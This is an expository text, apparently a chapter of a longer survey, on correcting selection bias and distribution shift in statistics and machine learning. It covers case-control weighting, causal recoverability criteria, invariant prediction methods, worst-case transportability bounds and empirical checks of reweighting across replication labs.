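Medical researchers often select on the outcome deliberately. In a case-control study of a rare disease, they recruit most of the ill and only a few of the healthy, because a random sample would contain hardly any cases. Suppose they recruit everyone who is ill and 10% of the healthy. Suppose also that the true risk is 0.20 for people exposed to dust (X = 1) and 0.05 for everyone else (X = 0).

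- Of 1,000 exposed people, 200 are ill and 800 are healthy. The study recruits 200 and 80 of them, so the risk in the sample is 200/280 = 0.71.
- Of 1,000 unexposed people, 50 are ill and 950 are healthy. The study recruits 50 and 95 of them, so the risk in the sample is 50/145 = 0.34.

The odds of illness, meaning the number of ill people per healthy person, are 0.25 for the exposed and 0.053 for the unexposed, so the odds ratio is 4.75. In the sample both odds are ten times as high, so their ratio is still 4.75.

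If the researchers know their recruitment rates, they can count each healthy participant ten times. This gives 200/(200 + 800) = 0.20 for the exposed and 50/(50 + 950) = 0.05 for the unexposed, which are the true risks. But the same sample gives other answers under other recruitment rates:

| Assumed share of healthy people recruited | Risk if exposed | Risk if unexposed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
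| 1% | 0.02 | 0.005 | 4.75 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.75 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.10 | 4.75 |
| 100% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 4.75 |

Weighting works the same way in every row, and researchers can't tell from the sample which row is correct. The guarantee depends on knowing that the study took 10% of healthy people, which the researchers learn from their recruitment records, not from the participants' data.

Other outside facts can replace the recruitment rates. Among the ill, and among the healthy, recruitment did not depend on exposure, so P(x|y) = Q(x|y). This is label shift, even though X causes Y. Bareinboim and colleagues show that the prevalence of the disease in the population is then enough to remove the bias. In this example, the share of exposed people in the population also works. Half of the population is exposed, compared with 80% of the sample's ill participants and 45.7% of its healthy ones.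 If q is the share of ill people in the population, then 0.5 = 0.8q + 0.457(1 − q), which gives q = 12.5% and, from that, the true risks. This calculation fails if exposure and illness are unrelated, because the two percentages in the sample are then equal. The share of exposed people therefore does not make Q(y|x) formally recoverable, which would require the calculation to work for every model that fits the diagram.

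A model trained on the unweighted sample would still rank people correctly, and its AUC would be the same in the sample as in the population, because the AUC compares a random ill person with a random healthy one. Anyone who needs only a ranking can therefore ignore this kind of selection, but the model's risk estimates, such as 71% for an exposed patient, would be wrong for the population.

The odds ratio cannot be recovered under every kind of selection. *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (Dufournet, Lanoy and colleagues, 2016) takes the exact condition from *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012). Within groups that share values of other recorded variables W, the odds ratio is recoverable if and only if X is independent of S given Y and W, or Y is independent of S given X and W. Road-safety researchers often have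 data only on severe accidents, and compare at-fault drivers with other drivers. Dufournet and colleagues point out that alcohol makes people drive faster and that speed makes accidents more severe. Alcohol therefore affects selection other than through fault, and fault also affects selection because it causes accidents. Neither independence holds, so these data cannot give the odds ratio for alcohol.

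### The diagram behind inverse-selection weights

The correct weight for a sampled person is Q(S=1)/Q(S=1|x,y), the overall selection rate divided by the rate for people with the same inputs and outcome. This weight corrects any kind of selection, as long as everyone has some chance of entering the sample. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008) derive it from Bayes' rule in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*. But estimating Q(S=1|x,y) directly requires the outcomes of people who did not enter the sample, so they make the common assumption that selection depends only on the inputs. The weight is then Q(S=1)/Q(S=1|x), and unlabelled data on the whole population are enough to estimate it.

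*Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) argues for the same assumption, that selection depends only on the inputs. Zadrozny considers this the most important case for practical work on classifiers, and more realistic than assuming no bias at all. If selection also depends on the outcome, Zadrozny writes, there is no hope of learning the relation between inputs and outcome without another variable that controls the selection. The assumption requires the inputs to include everything that affects selection. For example, a model that predicts a treatment's side effects needs every variable that doctors use to decide whom to treat, even those with no direct effect on the side effects.

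In a diagram, this assumption means that X blocks every path between Y and S. By the theorem, the sample then already gives the correct Q(y|x), and the weights only restore the distribution of the inputs. As with other covariate shifts, the weights help when a developer evaluates a model or trains a misspecified one.

Zadrozny sorts learning methods by whether selection on the inputs would affect their results given unlimited data. The analysis puts logistic regression among the unaffected methods, but this holds only if the true relation is logistic, as it is in Zadrozny's artificial example. In a test on the standard Adult dataset, Zadrozny made people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training data. As the training set grew, the bias hurt logistic regression less, while the error of naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent within each class, rose.

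Cortes and colleagues study the case where the developer has to estimate the weights. They group similar inputs and estimate Q(S=1|x) as the share of each group that has labels. For a family of kernel methods, they prove that the extra error from using estimated weights goes to zero as the rarest group in the training data grows. Their bound on this error is proportional to the square of the largest inverse selection probability, so if the group least likely to be selected has a 10% chance, the bound is a hundred times as large as it would be if everyone were selected.

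Cortes and colleagues tested the weights on nine regression datasets. Weights estimated from grouped inputs reduced the error on all nine. On one dataset, the error fell from 0.903 to 0.635, compared with 0.610 for the true weights. Kernel mean matching reduced the error on five datasets and increased it on four. They simulated selection based only on the inputs, so their assumption was true by construction. For each dataset, they also tried ten random selection rules and reported the one for which the true weights helped most. The experiment therefore measures how well the weights can be estimated when the assumption holds, and on problems where weighting can help most.

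The assumption is doubtful in a motivating example from *Sample Selection Bias Correction*, a set of slides by Afshin Rostamizadeh, one of the paper's authors. In the example, a disease classifier is trained on people who volunteered for testing, with inputs such as age, weight and family history. If people volunteer because family history worries them, the inputs explain the selection. But if some volunteer because they already have symptoms, the diagram contains the path disease → symptoms → S, which the inputs do not block.

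Bareinboim and colleagues object that machine-learning work assumes the selection probabilities can be modeled, which is often impossible in practice. Some of that work agrees, including *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Vogel, Achab and colleagues, 2020), which calls it unrealistic to assume that the developer knows the density ratio. *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (2019) says that the covariate shift assumption often fails under selection, and that the selection mechanism is often too complex to derive the weights. It also proves that, for a broad class of selection models, a model trained on a corrected loss learns at a rate of the same order as one trained on unbiased data.

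The theorem requires a diagram but not selection probabilities. Bareinboim and colleagues defend this requirement as Pearl and Bareinboim defend selection diagrams, by arguing that other procedures rely on the same knowledge without stating it. This is true of input-based weights, since assuming that selection does not depend directly on the outcome is a claim about the diagram. It is less true of a case-control study with good recruitment records, where the recruitment rates alone are enough to correct the bias.

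The theorem also assumes nothing about the form of the mechanisms. James Heckman's two-step method can correct for some selection on the outcome, but it assumes linear relations and normally distributed noise.

### What external data can add

Now suppose the study recruits everyone who has a cough and 10% of everyone else. The disease causes the cough, so the diagram is X → Y → W → S, where W = 1 means a cough. Suppose also that 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy cough, and that the true risks are the same as before. The risk in the sample is then 0.52 for the exposed and 0.19 for the unexposed, and Q(y|x) cannot be recovered from the sample alone.

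The remedy is a survey of the whole population that records exposure and coughs but diagnoses nobody. Among people with the same exposure who also agree on whether they cough, selection has nothing to do with the disease. The sample therefore shows the correct risk in each such group, and the survey gives the size of each group:

Q(y|x) = Σ_w P(y|x,w) Q(w|x).

In the sample, 67% of exposed people with a cough are ill, compared with 5.3% of exposed people without a cough. If the survey finds that 24% of exposed people cough, the risk of illness among all exposed people is 0.24 × 0.67 + 0.76 × 0.053 = 0.20.

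Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this formula works for any set of variables W such that Y is independent of S given X and W, if the sample includes W and the external data record W and X together. They do not prove that this condition is necessary. The direct causes of selection always satisfy the independence requirement if none of them is Y, but other sets may be cheaper to measure. An analyst can tell from a single check of the diagram whether the variables available in both datasets contain a suitable set, and can therefore plan a survey before paying for it.

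### Why causal effects are harder

To estimate the causal effect of X on Y, an analyst has to remove both selection bias and the influence of common causes of X and Y. Bareinboim and Tian point out in *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias* that combining a method for one problem with a method for the other doesn't always solve both.

In the advertising firm's home data, age affects both the ad format and sales. Suppose the firm keeps every record of a user who saw the video and a quarter of the other records, so that selection depends only on X. Then Q(y|x) is recoverable, and the sample correctly shows that 26% of video viewers buy. But older users see the video more often, so they make up 68% of the sample but only 50% of all users. Adjusting for age within the sample therefore gives 0.3 × 0.68 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.24 as the share who would buy if everyone saw the video, whereas the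 true share is 0.20.

With selected data alone and no unobserved common causes, Dufournet and colleagues report, the effect of X on Y is recoverable if and only if selection does not depend, even indirectly, on Y or on anything that affects Y other than through X. Age violates this condition, because it affects buying directly and selection by way of the ad format. The firm can fix the problem with a census of ages. Bareinboim and colleagues' selection-backdoor criterion gives conditions under which

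Q(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x,z) Q(z).

Here Z is age, and the formula gives 0.20. The external data do not need to include the ad format, but they would need to include it for a prediction that uses external data.

The criterion requires Z to remove both biases. In the cough example, adjusting for coughs removes the selection bias. But weighting by Q(w), the overall share of people who cough, gives the wrong effect, as it did with cholesterol in the drug trial. If half of the population is exposed, this calculation gives 0.17 for the exposed instead of 0.20.

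Hafer and Marx (2025), in *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias*, allow variables of this kind. Their running example is the effect of income on loan default when a bank sees defaults only on the loans it made. Financial literacy, which nobody records, affects both income and default. They assume that adjusting for a person's job removes this confounding. Spending and existing loans, which income affects, help explain who got a loan. Their method has three steps:

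1. Use the selected data to predict default from income, job and the other variables.
2. Use unselected data to average these predictions over spending and existing loans, among people with the same income and job.
3. Average the result over the jobs of the whole population.

This covers diagrams that the selection-backdoor criterion excludes, including the one with the cough, but it generally needs external data that record income together with the other variables. Hafer and Marx derive a practical estimator for linear relations with normal noise. When there is no confounding, it agrees with an earlier regression method and has lower variance. They tested it only on simulated and semi-synthetic data, so its performance on a real bank's loans is still unknown.

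Randomising the treatment removes confounding but not selection bias, as Bareinboim and Pearl stress, because it doesn't control who enters the trial. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) considers a trial of a pneumonia drug that recruits 70% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones, in a population where half of the cases are severe. If the drug cures 40% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones, the trial would show a cure rate of 52%, because 70% of its participants are severe cases, but the population rate would be 60%. Weighting the trial's results for severe and mild cases by their shares in the population gives the correct figure.

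To find out which variables need this treatment, He and colleagues draw the diagram twice, once for the world in which recruitment happens and once for the experiment, with the same background noise in both. If S is independent of the experiment's outcome in this double diagram, the trial needs no correction. For instance, recruiting people who already take the drug does not bias the trial if nothing affects both their taking it and their recovery. If severity affects both, the trial is biased unless the researchers adjust for it. He and colleagues describe their criteria as complete, but in their theorem the independence is only a sufficient condition, so a trial that fails the check may still be unbiased.

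## What can be promised when the diagram is unknown or leaves the answer open?

The transport algorithms need a causal diagram, and even with one there may be no exact answer. Without a diagram, an analyst who has labelled data from several environments can look for relationships that are the same in all of them, and hope that these also hold in the target. If a diagram is available but leaves the answer open, the analyst can calculate the highest target risk consistent with the diagram and the source data.

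### Testing every set of features

If the mechanism behind Y never changes, and Y shares no unobserved cause with its direct causes, then the distribution of Y given those direct causes is the same in every environment. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, use this fact to search for the direct causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

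1. For every subset of the features, test whether the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Return the features that appear in every subset kept.

Take the earlier example in which smoking causes cancer and cancer causes weight loss. Hospital A has the original figures, hospital B has 10% smokers instead of 50%, and hospital C screens more widely, so fewer of its cancer patients lose weight.

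| Features in the subset | Cancer risk compared | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | 5.5% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| Smoking | Smokers | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight loss | People losing weight | 41% | 19% | 26% |
| Both | Smokers losing weight | 57% | 57% | 40% |

With data from A and B, the subsets that pass are smoking alone and both features together. Smoking is the only feature in both subsets, so the method returns smoking. With data from A and C, the subsets that pass are the empty subset and smoking alone. These share no feature, so the method returns nothing.

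If each subset is tested at the 5% level, the method returns only direct causes with probability at least 95%, no matter how many subsets it tests or how few environments there are. This is because the true set of direct causes is one of the subsets tested, and the test wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time. When it is not rejected, everything the method returns is a direct cause. With a single environment, every subset passes, including the empty one, so the method always returns nothing.

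Finding all the direct causes requires more varied data. For linear models with normally distributed noise, Peters and colleagues prove that one extra environment can be enough if it changes the noise of every feature. If each environment changes only one feature, their result requires one environment per feature.

None of this bounds the target risk by itself. Suppose that only 5% of smokers at hospital D have cancer, because the mechanism behind the disease is different there. If D is one of the training environments, every subset fails the test, so the analyst learns that an assumption is false. If D is the target, nothing in the training data reveals the problem. The method is also slow with many features, since 30 features have over a billion subsets, and it needs features that are individually meaningful, unlike the pixels of an image.

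### Learning features that stay the same

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) designed *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM) for inputs such as images. IRM learns a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier h that uses these features. It solves

minimise Σ_e R_e(h∘Φ) over Φ and h, such that for every training environment e, h has the lowest R_e of all classifiers that use Φ.

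R_e is the risk in environment e. The constraint means that keeping the features and retraining the classifier on any one environment alone would not lower R_e there. A model that uses weight loss violates the constraint, because the best classifier at A would give people losing weight a predicted risk of 41%, while the best one at B would give them 19%.

How strict the constraint is depends on the loss. With squared error, the average of Y given the features has to match across environments. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim point out in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) that with the error rate, the risk given the features only has to be on the same side of one half in every environment. A feature that indicates a 60% risk at one hospital and a 95% risk at another would satisfy the constraint.

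The constrained problem is very hard to solve, so in practice people train a model f on

Σ_e [R_e(f) + λ (dR_e(w·f)/dw)²], with the derivative taken at w = 1.

The number w multiplies the model's output, so the derivative with respect to w is zero when slightly rescaling the output would not reduce the loss in that environment. With λ = 0 the objective is ERM, and a large λ forces the derivative towards zero in every training environment. The penalty is much weaker than the original constraint, because it compares the model only with rescaled copies of itself.

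### How many environments are enough?

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models with d inputs and an r-dimensional representation, the representation satisfies the constraint in all environments if it does so in more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments. With ten inputs and five dimensions, that means at least eight training environments.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) show in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM can prefer a model that relies on spurious features if there are no more environments than spurious features. A feature is spurious if its relation to Y can change between environments.

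In a small version of their construction, Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two spurious features each have independent normal noise with variance 1. At the first hospital, the first feature has mean Y and the second has mean 0. At the second hospital, these means are swapped. Neither feature has a stable relation to Y, but their sum has mean Y and variance 2 at both hospitals. The distribution of Y given the sum is therefore the same at both, and the sign of the sum predicts Y with an error rate of 24%. The sum satisfies IRM's constraint, and IRM will use it because it lowers the training risk. At a third hospital, where the first feature has mean −Y and the second has mean 0, the same rule is wrong 76% of the time.

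Training on the third hospital as well would prevent this. Each environment adds one equation that the weights on the spurious features must satisfy, and here the three equations force both weights to zero. In general, there must be more environments than spurious features, and an image may have thousands of spurious features.

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that even this many environments may not help. A flexible model can ignore the spurious features near the training data and use them everywhere else. The model then has a penalty of almost zero, but makes nearly the same predictions as ERM on a target far enough from the training data.

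Instead of IRM's constraint, other methods require a model to have the same average loss in every environment, which can reject the right model. The model that uses only smoking has a mean squared error of 0.050 at hospital A and 0.018 at hospital B, because smokers are harder to predict and B has fewer of them. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) compares reweighted losses instead. If we weight each patient by how common their smoking status is at the other hospital, this model's weighted loss is 0.009 at both.

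These weights have to depend only on the invariant features. Wong and colleagues warn that matching the hospitals on all inputs can make an invariant model look unstable. They prove that in linear regression, any model whose weighted losses are equal across environments has zero coefficients on the spurious features, provided that the environments outnumber those features and are in general position. But the theorem uses weights based on the true invariant features, while their algorithm has to estimate the weights as it learns those features.

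### Conditions for generalising everywhere

Some theoretical results describe what a model needs to do well in every environment, whichever method produced it. In *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) assume that core factors determine an image's label, and that the image also depends on non-core factors such as the background. They prove that a model has the lowest possible loss in the target if three conditions hold: the model ignores the non-core factors, it has the lowest possible loss in the source, and the source contains every core factor that occurs in the target. The overlap condition therefore applies only to the core factors. A model that has seen cows only on grass can recognise a cow on a beach, as long as it ignores the background. The theorem needs only one source environment, but only because it assumes the hard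 part, that the model ignores the background.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, separate necessary conditions from sufficient ones. They assume that an image determines the risk of each label and that the training environments together contain every value of the causal factors. A model that is to be optimal everywhere must obviously be optimal in each training environment. That becomes sufficient if any one of the following also holds:

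- The model's representation depends only on the causal factors.
- The training environments contain every combination of causal and spurious factors, including cows on beaches.
- The model is also optimal on copies of the training data altered in every way that leaves the causal factors alone, for example with every possible background.

Under these assumptions, P(y|x) is the same in all environments if x is the whole image. The problem is then covariate shift without overlap, and the training images do not show how the model should classify a cow on a beach.

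Vuong and colleagues argue that nobody can verify the sufficient conditions with only a few environments. Methods that push a model towards them can also break a second necessary condition, that the representation must keep all the input's information about the causal factors. For example, if smoking is the one cause of cancer in the data, and 50% of people smoke at hospital A but 10% at hospital B, methods that match the distribution of features across environments would discard smoking. Vuong and colleagues think this explains why such methods do not consistently beat ERM on benchmarks.

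The right invariance also depends on the causal structure, which is why Behnam and Wang's method chooses among several. The invariance for labels that cause the features requires each feature's distribution given the label to be stable. This would rule out smoking too, since smokers make up 91% of cancer patients at A and 53% at B. So even an analyst who draws no diagram has to make a choice that depends on the causal structure, or let an algorithm make it.

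### When the outcome's own mechanism changes

Invariant causal prediction and IRM both need a set of features such that the distribution of Y given those features is the same everywhere. At hospital D, where smoking causes cancer less often, neither smoking nor weight loss meets this condition. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) shows that predictions may still be possible if some effect of Y has a stable mechanism.

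In the example, 60% of people with cancer lose weight and 5% of people without it do, and suppose this is still true at D. The hospital has no diagnoses yet, but it can see that 7.75% of its smokers are losing weight. If p is the share of its smokers with cancer, then

0.0775 = 0.6p + 0.05(1 − p),

which gives p = 5%, the correct answer. This is the calculation for label shift, carried out separately for smokers and non-smokers.

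In general, Goddard and Xiang write

P_e(y|x) = ρ_y(x, ψ_e(x)),

where ρ_y is the same in every environment and ψ_e can vary but does not involve the labels. The labelled training data are enough to estimate ρ_y, and unlabelled target inputs are enough to estimate ψ_e. In the example, ψ_e is the share of people with a given smoking status who lose weight, and ρ_y is the rule that converts this share into a cancer risk.

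With L classes, the method needs L − 1 effects of Y whose mechanisms stay the same. The averages of these effects must differ enough between classes for the equations to have a single solution. The inputs x must include the other direct causes of these effects and exclude anything that Y affects. An unobserved cause of Y is a problem only if it also directly affects one of the chosen effects.

Since the analyst may not know which effects are stable, the algorithm tries different choices. For each, it estimates the target risk from unlabelled data and adds a penalty if the effects behave differently across the training environments. It could detect that weight loss is not stable if those environments included hospitals A and C, but not if they were only A and B. If D also screened more widely, 6.25% of its smokers would lose weight and the equation would give a cancer risk of 2.3% instead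 of 5%.

Goddard and Xiang's risk bound is the estimated target risk plus two terms, one for estimation errors and one for how far the separation into ρ and ψ is from holding in the target. An analyst cannot compute the second term without target labels.

In simulations with two classes, they reversed or weakened the influence of Y's direct causes in the target data but kept the mechanisms behind Y's effects the same. Their classifiers averaged about 95% accuracy, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network and 50% for a method that requires full invariance. Their method also did best on measurements from a real optical device, where the experimenters had changed the distribution of the outcome directly. Both tests suit the method because the mechanisms behind Y's effects didn't change.

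### The worst target that a diagram allows

Suppose the analyst has a diagram with shift nodes, but the target risk of a model is not transportable. Jalaldoust and colleagues consider every collection of causal models, one for each environment, that fits the diagram and reproduces the source data. They report the highest target risk among these collections. If the diagram is right, the true risk can't exceed this figure, and no lower figure can be guaranteed. They call this task partial transportability.

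Their main example has an outcome Y with ten direct causes, C₁ to C₁₀, and an unobserved cause U. All the variables are 0 or 1:

- U is 1 with probability 20%.
- Y is 1 if an odd number of the ten causes are 1 and 0 otherwise, except that U = 1 reverses it.
- W is a copy of U, which noise reverses 1% of the time in the first source, 2% in the second and 50% in the target.
- Z is a copy of Y 90% of the time and a copy of W otherwise.

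Each direct cause is 1 with probability 10% in the first source, 50% in the second and 70% in the target. The diagram has shift nodes on the direct causes and on W.

We can compare three classifiers. The first uses the direct causes to work out what Y would be without U, then reverses the answer if W = 1. The second does the same without W. The third predicts that Y equals Z. The error rates we compute from the description above differ by up to two percentage points from those in Jalaldoust and colleagues' table.

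| Classifier uses | First source | Second source | Target | Worst target allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct causes and W | 1% | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| Direct causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z, an effect of Y | 4.5% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The first classifier is wrong exactly when noise reverses W. It is by far the best in both sources, so ERM would choose it, but in the target it is no better than a coin toss. The second is wrong exactly when U = 1, which happens 20% of the time in every environment. The third is wrong only when Z copies W and W differs from Y. Z copies W 10% of the time, and W differs from Y about half the time in all three environments.

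The last column lets the shifting mechanisms change as much as they can. If noise always reversed W, the first classifier would always be wrong. If W always differed from Y, the third would be wrong 10% of the time. (The paper assumes that every combination of values has positive probability, so a real target can only come arbitrarily close to these limits.)

A model built on direct causes is therefore neither the only stable choice nor always the best. The ten causes carry no information about U, and a fifth of the outcomes depend on it. Z reflects the influence of U because it is a copy of Y. Z is not strictly an invariant predictor, since the chance that Y = 1 when Z = 1 is 98% in both sources and 95% in the target. With enough data, invariant causal prediction would reject Z and return the ten direct causes, whose error rate is four times that of Z in this target and twice that of Z in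 the worst case.

Direct causes can also fail altogether as predictors. Jalaldoust and colleagues simulate a disease modelled on Alzheimer's, in which blood pressure affects the disease and the two share unobserved causes such as diet. When the mechanism behind blood pressure changes, models that use blood pressure do no better than chance in the worst case. A model that uses only a symptom does better, because the way the disease produces that symptom has not changed.

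### Canonical models

Infinitely many causal models, with every possible kind of noise, fit a diagram, so searching them directly is impossible. Canonical models, an idea that goes back to Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl, reduce the search to a finite list of types. Suppose X = 1 means a doctor treats a patient and Y = 1 means the patient recovers. Whatever goes on in the patient's body, only four types of patient are possible: those who always recover, those who never do, those who recover only if treated and those who recover only if untreated. A canonical model gives the share of each type among treated and untreated patients.

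The search then maximises the target risk over these shares, under two sets of constraints. The model for each source must reproduce that source's data, and a mechanism with no shift node between two environments must have the same type shares in both. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that this maximum equals the worst risk over all causal models, so restricting the search to types does not change the result.

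They illustrate this with two binary variables, which we call treatment and recovery. The two share an unobserved cause, such as how ill the patient is. In the target, patients respond to treatment as in the first source, and doctors choose whom to treat as in the second. The model being evaluated predicts recovery for untreated patients and no recovery for treated ones. Its error rate is about 10% in the first source and 5% in the second.

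| First source | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 4.75% | 72.25% |
| Untreated | 18.25% | 4.75% |

Jalaldoust and colleagues report a worst-case error of 18% for this model and call it the best possible, but that figure is far too low. These data fit a population in which 72.25% of patients never recover, 18.25% always recover, and 9.5% recover only if treated. Doctors in the second source treat 14% of patients. The target has the same shares, but neither source shows which types of patient the target's doctors treat. The model predicts that untreated patients will recover and treated patients will not. If the target's doctors treat only patients who would recover anyway, the model is wrong for everyone treated (14%), everyone who never recovers (72.25%), and everyone who would recover only if treated (9.5%), for a total error of 95.75%.

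This target satisfies every constraint the paper lists, so the model's true worst-case error is at least 95.75%, higher than that of a coin toss. Good performance in both sources therefore doesn't guarantee good performance here.

### Searching with neural networks

A binary outcome with ten binary direct causes has 2^1024 possible types, a number with 309 digits. Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore also give a version that represents each mechanism by a neural network whose inputs are the variable's direct causes and random noise. Two variables that share an unobserved cause share some of this noise. If a mechanism has no shift node between two environments, both use the same network for it.

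Their training procedure, Neural-TR, first drops irrelevant variables and groups the rest, much as Correa and Bareinboim's algorithm does. It learns the groups that carry over from a source and keeps them fixed. For each remaining group, it sets up networks for the sources and the target, which share parameters for the mechanisms that do not change. It then adjusts these networks to maximize the target risk while still fitting the source data.

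They prove that the result approaches the true worst case as the amount of source data grows. The proof assumes that this adjustment finds the maximum, which gradient methods do not guarantee for neural networks. The risk at any target the search finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case risk, so a search that stops early makes a model look safer than it is.

This probably explains why Neural-TR's figures were too low in the example with ten causes. It gave a worst case of 90% for the classifier that uses W, where the true limit is 100%, and about 5% for the one that uses Z, where the limit is 10%. It still ranked the three classifiers correctly, but 5% is not a safe bound. Jalaldoust and colleagues also estimated the worst cases by drawing 10,000 causal models at random from those that fit the data, and say that the results match. But random draws rarely include the most extreme models,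 so this method can also underestimate the worst case.

### Training for the worst case

The same search can help train a model. Causal Robust Optimization (CRO), also from Jalaldoust and colleagues, starts with any classifier and uses Neural-TR to find a target on which it performs badly. CRO generates data from that target, adds them to a collection, and retrains the classifier to minimize its highest risk on any dataset in the collection. It repeats this until the search finds no target noticeably worse than those in the collection. If every search finds the true worst case, the final classifier has the lowest worst-case risk of all classifiers.

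They tested CRO on coloured handwritten digits, a standard test for reliance on spurious features. The task is to decide whether a digit is at least five, and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. The colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, so colour predicts the label better than the digit's shape does. In the diagram, only the mechanism that chooses the colour may change.

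| Method | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| ERM | 95% |
| Group DRO, which minimises the highest risk in any source | 90% |
| IRM | 65% |
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Training on grey images | 25% |
| CRO | 25% |

These figures are more trustworthy than those for the earlier examples because the search is much simpler. The only unknown is how often each label gets each colour, and the risk is highest when each label always gets the colour on which the classifier does worse. An analyst could find this worst case by measuring the classifier's error for each combination of label and colour.

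The training run also shows how CRO works. The first classifier guessed at random, and the target generated for it happened to pair green with the label 1 almost perfectly. The second classifier learned to rely on colour, so its error was close to 100% in the worst-case target, where the colours were swapped. The third had to do well on both datasets, so it ignored colour and reached a worst-case error of 25%, the lowest possible given the wrong labels.

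Group DRO does badly because it protects only against mixtures of the two sources, and in any such mixture the colour still agrees with the label at least 80% of the time. IRM's constraint is meant to rule out colour, but the trained model still relied on it enough to do worse than guessing. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because only CRO had the diagram. Anyone who knows that only the colour can change could get the same 25% error by converting the images to grey. If people in the target also write their digits differently, the diagram is missing a shift node and the error can exceed 25%.

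## How much of the shift in real data does reweighting remove?

If researchers know the outcomes in the target population, they can check how much of the difference between two populations reweighting removes. Most studies that have done this for treatment effects found that reweighting removes little of the difference. There is less evidence on predictive models, and it is more mixed.

### From one laboratory to another

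The largest check is *Beyond reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2025), which analyses 680 studies from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments. The studies cover 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. In the Pipeline project, 25 laboratories tested ten hypotheses about moral judgement in 29 populations. The project's leader invited these laboratories because they had access to people in whom the original findings should replicate. In Many Labs 1, 36 sites volunteered to repeat 13 experiments, on topics such as how people respond to gains and losses. All sites followed the same protocol as closely as they could, so treatment and outcome mean the same thing everywhere.

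For each hypothesis, Jin and colleagues take every pair of sites and treat one as the source and the other as the target. A method receives all the source data but only the target participants' covariates, which include age, gender, education, income and political ideology. It then has to predict the effect measured at the target site.

Suppose half of the participants, chosen at random, receive the treatment. Let φ be 2Y for a treated person and −2Y for an untreated one. The average of φ is the average effect of the treatment, so we can reweight φ just as we reweighted the loss. The covariate shift assumption now requires φ to have the same distribution in both populations among people with the same covariates.

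### Why they measure coverage

The true effect at the target site can only be estimated from a limited number of participants, so a prediction can miss the estimate by chance. Jin and colleagues therefore use each method to compute a 95% prediction interval, which should contain the target site's estimate 95% of the time if the method's assumptions hold. Coverage is the share of pairs of sites in which the interval contains the estimate.

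Coverage can also reveal errors that cancel out on average. Jin and colleagues cite a study by Kern, Stuart and others (2016) in which adjusting for covariates gave estimates that were unbiased on average across sites. Individual sites may still differ by much more than the method allows for.

Suppose the estimates at two sites each have a standard error of 0.1. If the true effects are equal, an interval of ±0.28 covers the difference between the estimates 95% of the time. If the true effects differ by a random amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.15, coverage falls to 82%. If larger samples reduce the standard errors to 0.02, coverage falls to 28%, because the interval shrinks but the real differences remain.

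| Basis of the 95% interval | Conditional shift it allows | Coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift of any kind | None | Too low | Sampling error only |
| Reweighting | None | Too low | Sampling error only |
| Worst case | Any, up to a fixed limit | Reaches 95% | Very wide |
| Jin and colleagues' bound | As strong as the covariate shift | Reaches 95% for most hypotheses | Much narrower than the worst case |
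| The same, calibrated on other hypotheses | In proportion to the covariate shift | Close to 95% | Close to the best possible for this method |

Jin and colleagues tried two forms of reweighting. Entropy balancing chooses the most even weights that make the covariate averages match, while the doubly robust estimator combines weights with a model of the outcome. Neither method's intervals reached 95% coverage, and sometimes their coverage was lower than that of intervals computed without adjusting for shift. Reweighting did not reliably bring the estimates closer to the target, and its intervals were too narrow to reflect the remaining uncertainty.

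The weights in this result were based on a few mostly demographic variables. Weights that included every variable that changes the effect might have done better, just as the advertising firm's weights worked once they included age. But researchers who transport an effect usually have variables like these, and they could not have told from the target's covariates that something was missing.

Jin and colleagues set the worst-case method's limit on the shift at the 99th percentile of the shifts they estimated across all pairs, using target outcomes. In practice, an analyst would not have those outcomes and would have to guess the limit. The intervals are also wide partly because the same limit applies to every pair, when most pairs need a smaller one.

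### Using the visible shift to predict the hidden one

To derive their own intervals, Jin and colleagues split the difference between two true effects into two parts. Write φ_P(x) for the average of φ among source participants with covariates x, and φ_Q(x) for the same average in the target. Then

θ_Q − θ_P = (E_Q[φ_P(X)] − E_P[φ_P(X)]) + E_Q[φ_Q(X) − φ_P(X)].

Correct reweighting removes the first part, which comes from the covariates. The second part is the conditional shift, and it remains. Earlier studies had found the first part to be small, which suggested that the conditional shift was the larger of the two. But the size of each part depends both on how much the population has changed and on how sensitive the effect is to that change. Jin and colleagues therefore measure the strength of each shift in standard deviations:

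- Covariate shift: t_X = √((1/L) Σ_ℓ (E_Q[X_ℓ] − E_P[X_ℓ])² / Var_P(X_ℓ)), where the L covariates are uncorrelated.
- Conditional shift: t_Y|X = E_Q[φ − φ_P(X)] / sd_P(φ − φ_P(X)).

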